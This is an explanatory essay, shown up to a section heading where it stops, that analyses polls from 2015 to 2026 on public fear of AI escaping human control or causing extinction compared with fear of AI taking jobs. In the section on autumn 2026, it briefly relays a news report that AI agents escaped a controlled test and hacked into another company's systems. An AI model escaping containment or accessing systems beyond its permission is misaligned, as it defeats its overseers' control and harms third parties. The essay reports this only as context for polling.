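# Fear of AI taking control and fear of AI taking jobs: how public opinion moved in 2023, and why human extinction became a public subject

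## What pollsters asked about AI, and what their questions can show

For about a decade, polls about artificial intelligence (AI) have tracked the fear that people may lose control of powerful AI systems, perhaps with deadly results for everyone, and the fear that AI may take people's jobs. Worry about machines taking jobs is much older. Until 2023, worry about losing control was mostly confined to specialists and science fiction, but that year it reached headlines and government statements. In March, four months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks, published an open letter (the pause letter) asking for a six-month halt to training the most powerful systems. In May, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement (the extinction statement) that ranked the risk of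 extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

Pollsters asked the public about both fears in 2023, and the answers look hard to reconcile. In January, 55% of Americans told Monmouth University (2023) that they were at least somewhat worried that intelligent machines could one day threaten the existence of the human race. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalogue that the research group AI Impacts updated until January 2024, lists two similar results from May 2023. In one, 54% told Quinnipiac University that AI poses a danger to humanity, and in the other, 61% told Reuters/Ipsos that they saw a risk to humanity's future. The catalogue also lists a March 2023 survey by the polling firm Public First, whose respondents put rising unemployment first among seven possible risks from advanced AI. When Public First asked how likely AI was to drive humanity extinct within a hundred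 years, the median answer was 1%.

All of these figures can be right at once, because the pollsters asked about different outcomes and asked in different ways.

### Control, extinction and jobs

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off powerful AI systems. Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. Loss of control could end in extinction, but people might also survive for centuries without regaining control. Existential risk is broader than extinction risk because it includes any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future, such as a dictatorship that AI makes impossible to overthrow. Some pollsters and journalists use "existential" more loosely, for any very large threat. Job loss means that AI takes over work people now do, whether the respondent's own job or jobs in general.

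A few invented questions show how easily these run together:

- Will AI control too much of daily life?
- Will people become unable to switch off advanced AI?
- Could AI cause the death of everyone on Earth?

Someone who is tired of automated phone menus and software that screens job applications can answer yes to the first question and no to the others. In one online survey in the AI Impacts catalogue, 63% expected AI to control too much of everyday life and 51% expected humans to be unable to control AI, so at least 12% of the sample believed the first without believing the second. Even a question about mass death may not be about extinction. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) asked Americans about an AI accident that kills "10 percent or more of all humans", which could still leave most people alive.

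Questions about work have the same problem. "Will AI hurt the economy?", "Will there be fewer jobs because of AI?" and "Do you worry that AI will take your job?" are related but separate questions. A retired teacher, for example, may say yes to the first two but has no job to lose. When 73% of Americans told Monmouth University that thinking machines would hurt "jobs and the economy", they were answering two questions at once. Someone who expects AI to bring fast growth but fewer jobs can't express both views in one answer. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* warns against such "double-barreled" questions because the answers are hard to interpret.

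Far more Americans expected AI to reduce jobs in general than worried about losing their own to technology. Bentley University's *Three in Four Americans Believe AI Will Reduce Jobs* (2023), a release on a survey done with the polling company Gallup, reported that about 75% of American adults expected AI to cut the number of jobs. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete* (2023) reported that only 22% of workers, interviewed that August, worried that technology would make their own job obsolete. The difference between "jobs" and "my job" doesn't explain the whole gap, because Bentley asked adults what they expected of AI, while Gallup asked workers what they worried about from technology. Still, quoting the 75% as the share of people afraid for their livelihood overstates that share more than threefold.

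### Four kinds of question

A prompted question, such as Monmouth's, names a danger and asks for a reaction, so it measures how concerned people are once an interviewer has raised the danger. Respondents don't have to choose among dangers, and the same person can report being worried about AI, nuclear war and an asteroid. Mild worry also tends to count the same as dread, since pollsters usually combine the "somewhat" and "very" answers into a single figure.

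A list question asks respondents to choose one or a few of several dangers, or to rank them, so it measures relative priority. Suppose ten people all fear both losing control of AI and losing jobs to it, and nine of them fear the job losses more. If they were asked about each danger in a separate prompted question, 100% would say they were worried about each. If they were given a list question that allowed only one choice, 90% would choose jobs and 10% would choose control, even though their feelings were the same in both surveys.

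Two polls of April 2023 in the AI Impacts catalogue resemble this invented case. YouGov asked about a series of threats, and 46% of respondents were concerned that AI would end the human race. The research organisation Rethink Priorities asked which of five named threats, or some other cause, was most likely to lead to human extinction, and 4% chose AI. The comparison is imperfect because one pollster asked about concern and the other about likelihood. A low ranking is therefore weak evidence that people dismiss a danger, and a high figure on a question that names the danger is weak evidence that they consider it the greatest threat.

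The result of a list question also depends on how the pollster divides the options. In January 2002 Pew asked half of a sample whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 34% chose foreign policy. For the other half, Pew replaced foreign policy with "the war on terrorism", and 52% chose that. A pollster who split job loss into three options and left loss of control as one could probably change which option ranked first.

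Some surveys that present a list of problems work like prompted questions, because respondents rate each problem separately and don't have to choose between them. Zhang and Dafoe, for example, asked each respondent to rate five problems drawn at random from a set of 13. Respondents rated an accident that kills a tenth of humanity as less important than a vaguer problem, machines that unintentionally act against their users' values. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that people discounted the accident because they thought it improbable. Ratings of "importance", and probably of "worry", reflect both how bad an outcome would be and how likely it seems.

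An open question names no danger and records people's own words. It measures salience, meaning how readily a subject comes to mind. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew Research Center asked voters which one issue had mattered most to them. Of those who could pick from five options, 58% chose the economy, compared with 35% of those who had to supply their own answer. In this second group, 43% gave an answer that was not among the five. Open answers about AI are often too vague to show which danger people have in mind. When Fox News asked voters for their reactions to AI in May 2023, common replies included "afraid", "scared" or "dangerous" (16%) and general dislike (11%). Someone thinking of killer robots or of a threatened office job could give either reply. The order of questions also matters, because more people will mention extinction in an open answer if the interviewer has already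 asked about it.

The fourth kind is an open question that doesn't mention AI. Each month Gallup asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (Gallup, 2026). Respondents can name any problem, so the share who name AI is a rough measure of its political weight. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table for September 2026, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living, 1% unemployment or jobs, and 1% the advancement of computers and technology. The question is a poor guide to private worry. Gallup reported that same month that 27% of workers feared technology could make their jobs obsolete, and many of them presumably named inflation or the government when asked about the country. The categories also don't separate the two fears neatly, because "AI is taking our jobs" could go under either unemployment or technology.

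### Who answers

In a probability sample everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, and that chance is never zero. Gallup approximates this by dialling random telephone numbers. In an opt-in online panel, people have volunteered to take surveys, often many of them, and the pollster picks respondents from the volunteers. As PBS's *Your guide to understanding polls* notes, such volunteers may not resemble the wider population. Pollsters try to repair this. YouGov, which ran Zhang and Dafoe's survey, first drew a random target sample of American adults and then looked for panel members who matched it on the main demographic variables. Matching on age and education cannot guarantee a match on attitudes to technology, and people who answer online surveys for a hobby may well be unusual in that respect. (An online survey need not be opt-in, since a pollster can recruit an online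 panel at random.)

The difference matters for the margin of error, the familiar "plus or minus three points". If a survey with that margin, at the usual 95% level, were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the results would fall within three points of the figure that interviewing everyone would give. This assumes random selection, and AAPOR (2022), the American pollsters' professional association, holds that only probability samples should carry such a margin. *Sampling Error* (Langer 2008) gives a margin of about three points for the standard case of 1,000 adults who split evenly on a question.

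Sample type does not explain the puzzle of 2023, though. Monmouth and Quinnipiac interviewed people by telephone and Reuters/Ipsos surveyed them online, and all three found majorities who saw AI as a threat to humanity.

### Measuring change

Polls by different firms are poor evidence that opinion moved. AI Impacts points out that similar questions from different surveys vary in population, method, context and especially phrasing, and any of these differences can produce a gap that looks like a trend. Sound evidence of change requires asking comparable samples the same question, in the same words, at different dates. Monmouth asked some of the same questions in 2015 and 2023, so its two polls are better evidence of change than a larger number of unrelated polls. The surrounding questions should also stay the same, because they can affect the answers. In December 2008, Pew Research Center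 found that 78% of Americans were dissatisfied with the state of the country. The figure was 88% when the interviewer had just asked about President Bush.

Even identical questions give slightly different results each time, because each poll reaches different people. Franklin (2002), in *The ‘Margin of Error’ for Differences in Polls*, sets out the margin for a difference between two independent polls:

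1.96 × √(p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two results written as proportions, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people interviewed, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. Suppose that 40% fear loss of control in one year and 45% in the next, with 1,000 respondents each time. The two terms under the root are 0.40 × 0.60/1,000 = 0.00024 and 0.45 × 0.55/1,000 = 0.0002475. The square root of their sum is about 0.0221, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.043, or 4.3 points. The five-point rise is slightly larger than this margin, and the true rise could plausibly be anything from under one point to more than nine. In a real example from Franklin, approval of President Bush dropped from 36% to 32% between two polls of about 1,000 people in early 2007, which was less than the 4.15-point margin for the difference.

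In practice, the margin of error is usually wider than the formula gives. Pollsters weight their data, counting some respondents more heavily so that the sample matches the population, and Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains that this adds variability. For the 1,200 adults whom Gallup interviewed in July 2026, the simple formula for a single poll gives 2.8 points, while Gallup states four. If each poll has a margin of four points, the margin for a change between them is about 5.7, so the hypothetical rise from 40% to 45% no longer counts as evidence of a real change. Polls also have sources of error other than sampling. Gigafact's *Do most election polls have a higher margin of error* cites a study of 4,221 late-campaign polls whose real margin was six to seven points, about twice the usual stated one. Election pollsters can compare their estimates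 with the result, but there is no vote to show the true share of people who fear AI.

Since 2017, Gallup has asked workers whether they worry about losing their own jobs to technology. The share who worried stayed between 13% and 17% through 2021, when it was 15%, then reached 22% in August 2023, a statistically significant rise. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports 27%, up seven points in a year, which implies 20% in 2025. The drop from 22% to 20% could easily be noise, but the rise from 15% to 27% over five years is much harder to dismiss as noise.

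How high a fear stands and how fast it is growing are separate facts, and arguments about 2023 often slide from one to the other. Take these invented results, again with 1,000 people in each poll:

| Fear | First poll | Second poll | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI escapes human control | 10% | 20% | +10 points (doubled) |
| AI takes many jobs | 50% | 52% | +2 points (within the margin) |

A newspaper could accurately report that fear of runaway AI has doubled while fear for jobs has stalled, or that people are more than twice as likely to fear for jobs as to fear losing control of AI. Fear of runaway AI doubled partly because it started low. The same ten-point rise would have increased fear for jobs by only a fifth, and a percentage that starts above 50 cannot double.

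## The view that fear of AI taking control grew faster than fear of job loss

On one reading of the polls, fear of job loss was already high before 2023 and barely changed, while fear that AI might escape control or end humanity started lower and rose quickly. Only polls that repeat the same questions over time can support this claim. The ideal evidence would be a poll that offered both job loss and "AI becoming too powerful and taking control" as answers on two or more dates around 2023.

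No poll seems to have tracked both fears over time. Our World in Data, which charts long-run trends, notes that comparable opinion data on AI over many years are rare because most surveys capture a single moment. Some of these surveys cover both fears. In one from the AI Impacts catalogue, 71% of respondents were concerned about jobs and 67% about AI "becoming uncontrollable". The two figures are close, but a single survey can't show which fear was growing.

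The repeated questions are about extinction or a threat to humanity's existence, which are imperfect proxies for loss of control. For example, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that in an American survey in 2023, 47.9% of participants agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and 57.2% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 5% of participants agreed with both statements. Perhaps they were thinking of people using AI to kill on a vast scale, or perhaps they were agreeing with any statement they were shown.

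### Both fears in the same poll

Monmouth University came closest to comparing the two trends directly, because it asked about both fears in 2015 and again in January 2023. The share of Americans who were at least somewhat worried that intelligent machines could one day threaten humanity's existence rose from 44% to 55%. The share who expected such machines to harm jobs and the economy went from 72% to 73%.

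If each poll reached 800 adults, a common size for a national telephone poll, the margin of error for the change between two polls would be 4.9 points for the question about humanity's existence and 4.4 points for the question about jobs. The 11-point rise in the first is more than twice its margin. It would still exceed the margin if weighting had widened each poll's margin to six points, which would make the margin for the change 8.5 points. The one-point rise in the jobs answer is well within its margin, and the true change could be anything from a fall of about three points to a rise of about five.

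This shows only that one fear rose and that the other did not detectably rise. To show that one rose faster, we need to test the difference between the two changes, which is ten points. Combining their margins as √(4.9² + 4.4²) gives a margin of 6.6 points for that difference. The real margin is probably a little smaller, because the same people answered both questions and those who worry about one danger tend to worry about others. The Monmouth polls therefore support the claim, at least for the period between them.

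The jobs answer had little room to grow because 72% had already given it, but that doesn't explain why it grew more slowly. One way to allow for this is to compare odds, meaning the share who hold a view divided by the share who don't. The odds of worrying about humanity's existence rose from 44/56 to 55/45, a factor of about 1.6. The odds of expecting harm to jobs and the economy rose from 72/28 to 73/27, a factor of 1.05.

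Timing is a bigger problem with using Monmouth as evidence about 2023. Its second poll came two months after ChatGPT's release but before the pause letter and the extinction statement, so neither document can have caused any of the 11-point rise. Because Monmouth has no figures between 2015 and 2023, we also can't tell whether most of the rise came in 2016 or in December 2022. The jobs question also covers the economy, so growing fear for jobs and shrinking fear for the economy could have offset each other.

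A second American series fits the first half of the claim. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* also reports three measures of general threat from AI that researchers took in both 2021 and 2023. All three rose significantly, to 74.7%, 70.4% and 58.7%. This narrows the period of the rise to two years, but the measures concern harm in general, so someone who had lost work to a chatbot could have scored high on them.

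### How Britons think humanity might end

The clearest jump around 2023 was in Britain. The polling firm YouGov has periodically asked Britons to choose up to three things they think are most likely to cause human extinction. YouGov (2023) reported that 5% chose "robots/artificial intelligence" in 2016, 7% in February 2022, and 17% in June 2023, just after the extinction statement.

Sampling error can't account for the ten-point rise. YouGov (2022) interviewed 1,747 adults for the February 2022 survey, and even if the 2023 sample had only 1,000 people, the margin of error for the change would be 2.6 points. But rounding and noise could have produced the earlier rise from 5% to 7%. Britons' views of AI as a cause of extinction thus hardly changed in the six years before 2022, then changed a good deal in about 15 months.

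AI was also the only option on the list whose share rose over those 15 months. Respondents could choose no more than three dangers, so anyone who had already chosen three had to drop one to add AI. The rise is therefore better evidence of a change in priorities than the same rise would be on a question about AI alone.

It is weaker evidence that people became more afraid. The share of Britons who thought extinction was likely in their lifetime stayed between 9% and 11%. The question about causes is nearly hypothetical, since it asks what will have killed humanity if it does die out, and people can change their answer without becoming more afraid. When YouGov asked in 2022 whether extinction would more likely result from technology or from the environment, 27% said technology and 51% said the environment. In the same survey, 47% thought extinction was more than a thousand years away or would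 never happen, which suggests that many of the people choosing from the list were speculating about a very remote event.

Support for official action rose even more. In June 2023, 64% of Britons said that the government should be developing realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, 20 points more than a year earlier and 37 points more than in 2016. But contingency plans sound cheap and sensible, and people will endorse them for dangers they hardly think about. In the same survey, 62% wanted plans for meteorites and 64% for volcanoes and tsunamis. In 2023 AI became one of the dangers that most Britons think the government should prepare for, though support was still much higher for plans for nuclear threats (88%), pandemics (87%) and climate change (82%).

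YouGov's list covered possible causes of human extinction, so it had no option about work. The British figures therefore show that fear of extinction from AI grew rapidly, but comparing it with fear of job loss requires other polls.

### Naming AI without a prompt

Seeing "robots/artificial intelligence" on a list may simply remind a respondent of a recent headline, but an open question gives no such reminder. In December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that works to raise public awareness of existential risks, began asking Americans to list the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within the next 100 years. The group counts people as "aware" if they name AI or something similar. "Robots" and "computers" count, but "technology" doesn't.

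The figures below are from Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The margins of error assume 350 respondents in April 2023 and 300 on all other dates.

| Date | Named AI | Change | Margin for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | +5 points | 4.5 points |
| April 2024 | 15% | +3 points | 5.3 points |
| December 2025 | 24% | +9 points | 6.3 points |
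| 2026 | 34% | +10 points | 7.2 points |

The first rise is the one that bears on 2023, and it only just passes. Existential Risk Observatory gives the more exact figures of 6.9% and 12.3%, a difference of 5.4 points, so the true rise could plausibly be anything from one point to ten. The result depends somewhat on the size of the December sample, but it would hold unless that sample had fewer than about 145 people. The group tested seven news items on its participants in each round, after asking this question, so the two samples were probably of similar size. (The Observatory describes the rise as "a growth of 178 percent". In fact 12.3 is 178% *of* 6.9, and the growth was 78%.)

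The next rise, to April 2024, could easily be noise. The two after that are clearer, and together they are much larger than the change in 2023. If this series is right, most of the growth in Americans' willingness to name AI as a cause of extinction came after 2023, when the subject became famous.

The Observatory's results should be treated with caution because the margins of error assume random selection, and the Observatory recruits through Prolific, an online service whose members take part in studies for pay. People who spend their free time on research websites probably hear about AI sooner than most. YouGov (2025) put the list of extinction causes to 1,128 Americans in August 2025, and 16% chose robots or AI. Four months later, 24% of the Observatory's respondents named AI without being shown a list, even though fewer people usually volunteer an answer than pick it from a list. Opinion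 may have moved in those four months, and the two questions aren't identical, but the most likely explanation is that the Observatory's respondents think about AI more than the average American does. That would make the Observatory's percentage too high, but it would distort the trend only if the views of Prolific's members had also changed faster than everyone else's. This is quite possible, since so much online work came to involve AI during the period.

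The Observatory also has a stake in the result. It wants awareness to grow because it thinks awareness makes regulation more likely, and it decides which answers count. A fixed coding rule limits how much this interest can affect the count, and the group openly reports that some participants don't take the questions seriously and that some contradict themselves. It also doesn't regard the 34% by itself as very meaningful. These reservations are hard to reconcile with a headline about what share of "the US public" is aware.

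The label "aware" is also questionable. When Existential Risk Observatory published the December 2025 result, a reader objected that people may know the claims about AI well and still think three other dangers are more likely. The reader added that a ranking doesn't show how likely people think any of the dangers are. Two people can give the same three answers even if one puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in five and the other at one in a million. The author replied that the group had also asked for probabilities, and that the two methods usually showed similar trends. The open question does measure salience well, and the direction of change in salience is fairly clear.

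### Whether job fears really stood still

The second half of the claim, that fear of job loss barely moved, has weaker support. The main evidence for it is Monmouth's question about jobs and the economy in general. When Gallup asked workers about their own jobs, the share who were worried rose from 15% in 2021 to 22% in 2023, the largest rise in its series up to then. Almost all of the increase came from workers with a college education.

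Gallup's seven-point rise is smaller than Monmouth's 11-point rise, but the odds grew by about the same factor, 1.6 (from 15/85 to 22/78 in Gallup's case), and did so over two years rather than eight. The two extinction series grew faster. The odds that a Briton would choose AI from YouGov's list rose by a factor of 2.7 between February 2022 and June 2023, and the odds that an Observatory respondent would name it rose by a factor of 1.9 in four months. These are different questions put to different people in two countries, so the ranking is only suggestive. The safest claim is that fear of extinction from AI grew faster than the expectation that AI would harm jobs in general. It is much less certain that it also grew faster than workers' fear for their own jobs.

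Both fears may have grown because Americans became more negative about AI in general. Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since, including in June 2026. That 14-point rise in eight months was as sudden as any change in the extinction polls, even though Pew did not mention extinction or jobs in the question.

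### From 2023 to 2026

For about two years after the alarm of 2023, polls mostly didn't show a steady rise in concern. YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are that AI could end the human race, and the table gives the share who were very or somewhat concerned.

| Date | Cause named in the question | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | AI | 46% |
| November 2023 | AI | 43% |
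| November–December 2024 | AI | 36% |
| March 2025 | AI | 37% |
| June 2025 | AI | 43% |
| February–March 2026 | "a technology" | 41% |

The first figure is from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI …* (2023), which sampled 20,810 adults, and the second is from a YouGov survey of 1,989. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* relayed the result for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) reported both results for 2025. The seven-point fall between November 2023 and the end of 2024 is very probably real, because it is about twice the simple margin of error for the change. The recovery in the spring of 2025 is less certain. YouGov states a margin of about four points for its June survey, and if the March survey had the same margin, the six-point rise only just exceeds the 5.7-point margin for the change.

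The share of Americans who were concerned about AI ending the human race fell by ten points in the 20 months after April 2023. YouGov asked its April question within two weeks of the pause letter, when the subject was all over the news, and some of that concern evidently faded along with the coverage. Over roughly the same period, the share who named AI in the Observatory's open question didn't fall, and may have risen slightly. The two results are compatible because people can become more familiar with an idea and less worried about it, as often happens when an alarming claim has been around for a while without coming true.

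YouGov changed its wording in early 2026, asking 2,177 Americans about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race. It found that 41% were concerned. The question covers nuclear weapons and engineered viruses as well as AI, so it should produce a higher figure than a question about AI alone. But it doesn't name AI, which was in the headlines, and that could lower the figure. The 41% therefore can't show whether concern about AI has risen or fallen since YouGov's earlier polls.

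By September 2026, 61% of American liberals were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity, up from 42% in 2023, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The share of conservatives barely changed, going from 45% to 44%. If a quarter to a third of Americans call themselves liberal, the change among liberals alone would add about five or six points to the national figure. The national share is therefore probably above its 2023 level, unless moderates have become less worried.

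This division is new. In 2023 conservatives were, if anything, slightly more worried than liberals. In the August 2025 list question, 18% of Republicans chose AI as a likely cause of extinction, compared with 12% of Democrats. Part of that gap came from the format, since 56% of Democrats used one of their three choices on climate change and only 12% of Republicans did. But there was no sign in those figures of the 17-point gap in the opposite direction that YouGov found a year later. When a fear grows in only one political group, party loyalty may have as much to do with it as views about AI. President Trump had by then opposed slowing AI development, which may have made his opponents more inclined to worry about AI and his supporters less so.

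Other polls from the autumn of 2026 show high levels of concern but use new questions. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. This figure is not comparable with the 54% who told the same pollster in May 2023 that AI poses a danger to humanity, because people can be "somewhat concerned" about something that "could potentially" happen without believing that AI poses a danger. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% said humans who use AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents, so much of what looks like fear of AI taking control may be fear of how other people will use it.

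These polls followed a summer of alarming news. According to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and a researcher had left Anthropic over fears of an existential threat. The Reuters/Ipsos poll in that report found that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% a month before. This was the highest figure since the poll first asked the question in March, but the three-point rise could be noise, since the poll had 1,277 respondents and a three-point margin of error. Quinnipiac found that the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had hardly changed since March. An earlier burst of concern faded after April 2023, and only later polls can show whether this one lasts longer.

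There is less polling evidence for Britain. In December 2025, YouGov found that 75% of Britons were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, but that question is much broader than the one about causes of extinction, where AI stood at 17% in 2023. YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human …* (2026) changed the wording again in September, asking whether this was a realistic or an unrealistic prospect. That question measures belief, whereas the American one measures concern. YouGov also published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* that month. Its title suggests that British opinion was moving in the same direction as American opinion, though "impact" covers jobs as well as survival.

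Whether job fears rose over these three years depends on the question asked. In YouGov's polling, the share of workers concerned that AI will make them lose their job, hours or pay barely changed. It was 35% in both July 2023 and June 2025, and YouGov (2026) put it at 36% in the spring of 2026. But Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Gallup's measure of workers' fear of obsolescence has also risen. The claim that fear of AI taking control kept growing faster than fear of job loss after 2023 therefore rests mainly on the Observatory's small samples and on responses from American liberals.

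### Growth and rank

Even if all these rises are real, fear of AI taking control grew quickly from a low base and remained less common than fear of job loss. After Monmouth's 11-point rise, the share of Americans who expected harm to jobs and the economy was still 18 points higher than the share who worried about humanity's existence, down from a 28-point gap in 2015. At that pace, the gap would not close until about 2037.

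AI's rank among dangers to human survival was also modest. In Britain in June 2023 it was still far behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%). When YouGov asked Americans that April about nine possible causes of extinction, AI came fifth for concern, well behind nuclear weapons and world war at 66% each. At the height of the publicity about extinction in 2023, YouGov also asked Britons what first came to mind when they thought about AI. In response, 17% mentioned something apocalyptic and 52% mentioned everyday consequences such as the effect on jobs and society.

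Someone who holds the view can fairly reply that it was only ever about growth. Politicians and journalists have good reason to notice a fear that more than doubles in 15 months before it becomes the largest fear. But this reply makes the view much narrower. Answers to the repeated questions support the headline "AI extinction fears surge", but not "the public now fears extinction more than unemployment".

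The closest result to a tie came much later. In October 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. About eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting the country's workforce. This question, unlike the earlier ones, was about control itself and not extinction. But it has results from only one date and asks what the government should do, so it can't show that one fear caught up with the other. Respondents also rated each goal separately, and jobs might still have come out well ahead if they had been made to choose one.

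## The view that job loss remained the larger fear

The opposing view is that job loss was still the more common fear even after fear of AI taking control had grown quickly. The best evidence comes from surveys that asked the same people about both dangers at the same time and limited how many they could choose. Differences in sample or date therefore can't explain why one danger was chosen more often than the other.

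### Both dangers on one list

The British government ran one of these surveys less than three months after the extinction statement. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Public attitudes to data and AI* covers 4,225 UK adults who answered online between 11 and 23 August 2023. Respondents first read that some people had suggested AI might pose risks to society. They were then asked which items on a list "represent the greatest risks from the use of AI in society", and could choose up to three.

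In March 2023 Public First had asked 2,052 American adults a similar question, letting them choose up to three of "the most important potential risks from advanced AI". The table gives the main results of both surveys. A dash means there is no figure for that item.

| Danger | UK, August 2023 | US, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Job displacement (UK) or rising unemployment (US) | 45% | 44% |
| Loss of human creativity and problem-solving | 35% | – |
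| Humans losing control over AI (UK) or AI trying to take over or destroy civilisation (US) | 34% | 30% |
| More dangerous military robots | – | 34% |
| Online misinformation and deception | – | 31% |
| AI decisions that people can't understand or explain | 23% | – |
| Cybercrime and terrorism | 23% | – |
| Bias | 14% | 24% |
| Economic inequality | – | 21% |
| Electricity consumption | – | 15% |

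Job loss led loss of control by 11 points in Britain and by 14 in the United States. The margin of error for a gap between two options in the same survey is:

1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/n)

Here p₁₂ is the share of respondents who chose both options. It isn't known for either survey, but the margin of error is widest when p₁₂ is zero, at 2.7 points for the British gap and 3.7 for the American one. Weighting would widen these margins, but not nearly enough to account for the gaps.

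Public First finished interviewing on 19 March, a few days before the pause letter, so job loss was the larger fear both before and after the warnings that brought human extinction to public attention. The two surveys covered different countries and offered different options, so the smaller gap in August isn't evidence that fear of AI taking control had grown relative to fear of job loss.

The two surveys show that more people listed job loss than losing control among their top three dangers, but they count all three choices equally. In principle, everyone who chose losing control could have considered it the worst danger, while most of those who chose job displacement considered it the second or third worst. That is unlikely, but only a question that allowed a single choice could rule it out.

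Loss of control was also a common worry. A third of UK adults chose it, statistically level with the loss of creativity and well ahead of biased or unexplainable decisions. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation concluded that the public had no single dominant concern.

The centre's report uses the term "existential risks" for both humans losing control over AI and the use of AI for cybercrime and terrorism. This is a very loose use of the term, since using AI to steal from bank accounts doesn't threaten humanity's survival. Only the 34% who chose loss of control can be counted as fearing it. The figures for the two risks shouldn't be added to claim that 57% of the public feared existential risks, more than feared job displacement. Some people probably chose both, so the share who chose at least one could be anywhere from 34% to 57%. Adding figures would inflate job fears even more, because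 the centre also treats lost creativity and problem-solving as a labour-market concern, and the share who chose that or job displacement could be anywhere from 45% to 80%.

Public First's list split each fear between two options. Respondents worried about work could choose unemployment or inequality, and those worried about killer machines could choose military robots or an AI takeover. The second split may have mattered more, because more respondents chose military robots than a takeover. But military robots that obey their commanders are a different danger from an AI that nobody controls, so not every answer about military robots should be counted as fear of losing control.

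(One of Public First's tables seems to contain an error. Its heading asks about the potential *benefits* of AI, but the answers are the same list of risks. Unemployment comes first in that table as well, with 29%, and takeover has 17%.)

Among Americans, 45% of those aged 18 to 24 chose unemployment, as did 43% of those aged 65 and over. Most of the older group had presumably retired, so they can't have been thinking mainly of their own jobs. The share who chose an AI takeover was 39% in the youngest group and 22% in the oldest, so unemployment led by only six points among the youngest and by 21 among the oldest. The youngest group had 290 people, so six points could easily be noise. It therefore isn't clear that job loss was the more common choice among young Americans even before the warnings of 2023.

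The British government repeated its survey in July and August 2024 with 4,947 online respondents. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024) doesn't give results for the three-choice list of AI risks, but it does report how respondents rated AI's likely effect on various areas of life. 40% expected a negative effect on job opportunities for themselves and their families, and 44% expected one on the trustworthiness of online news and information. Loss of control isn't among the areas the report discusses.

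In 2023, 43% expected a negative effect on job opportunities for people like them. The three-point fall is slightly more than the simple margin of two points, but it may not be real, because the two reports describe the item in different words. Even a real fall would not show how fear of job loss compared with fear of loss of control in 2024.

### What came to mind first

A list of dangers can remind people of ones they would not have thought of themselves, so it helps that YouGov asked Britons in 2023 about their first thoughts on AI. Everyday implications came to mind for 52% and apocalyptic ones for 17%, even though the extinction statement had just been in the headlines. This is good evidence that most Britons did not associate AI with extinction. It is weaker evidence about jobs, because the 52% covers a range of everyday effects, including those on "jobs and society". If only a third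 of that group had jobs in mind, about as many people would have thought of jobs as of an apocalypse.

The British government's surveys also asked people who had heard of AI to type one word for how they felt about it. "Scary" made up about 9% of the valid answers in 2022, 12% in 2023 and 14% in 2024, while "robot" fell from 7% to 4% and then to 3%. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology suggests that people were moving from sensational ideas of AI to more realistic ones as they got used to chatbots. The rise in "scary" as "robot" declined is evidence against attributing the fear to films about killer machines. But people can fear losing control of software that has no body, and the one-word answers don't show what scared them.

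The department also looked at social media posts about AI's risks in 2024. News organisations' accounts often presented the subject sensationally and drew on a well-known technology figure's warnings about a threat to humanity. Posts in general covered surveillance, misinformation, fake media and cyberattacks, and showed clear concern about jobs. This fits the view that loss of control was more prominent in the news than in ordinary conversation. The analysis is impressionistic, though, because the report gives no counts of posts.

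The widest comparison of the dangers is AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), which draws on some 28 surveys from that year. It names three groups of perceived risks as the most salient:

- misinformation and deepfakes
- automation
- surveillance, loss of privacy and hacking

It describes autonomous weapons, losing control of AI and AI bias as less salient. This supports the view that people feared job loss more than AI taking control, but not that job loss was their largest fear about AI.

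The ranking is one reviewer's judgement. The review doesn't explain how to combine surveys that asked different questions, and it refers readers to the AI Impacts catalogue for the evidence. Public First's results, which are part of that evidence, only partly fit the ranking. Military robots came ahead of misinformation, and an AI takeover was only one point behind misinformation. But the part that matters most here, automation ahead of loss of control, agrees with the lists from both countries.

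### Jobs in general and one's own job

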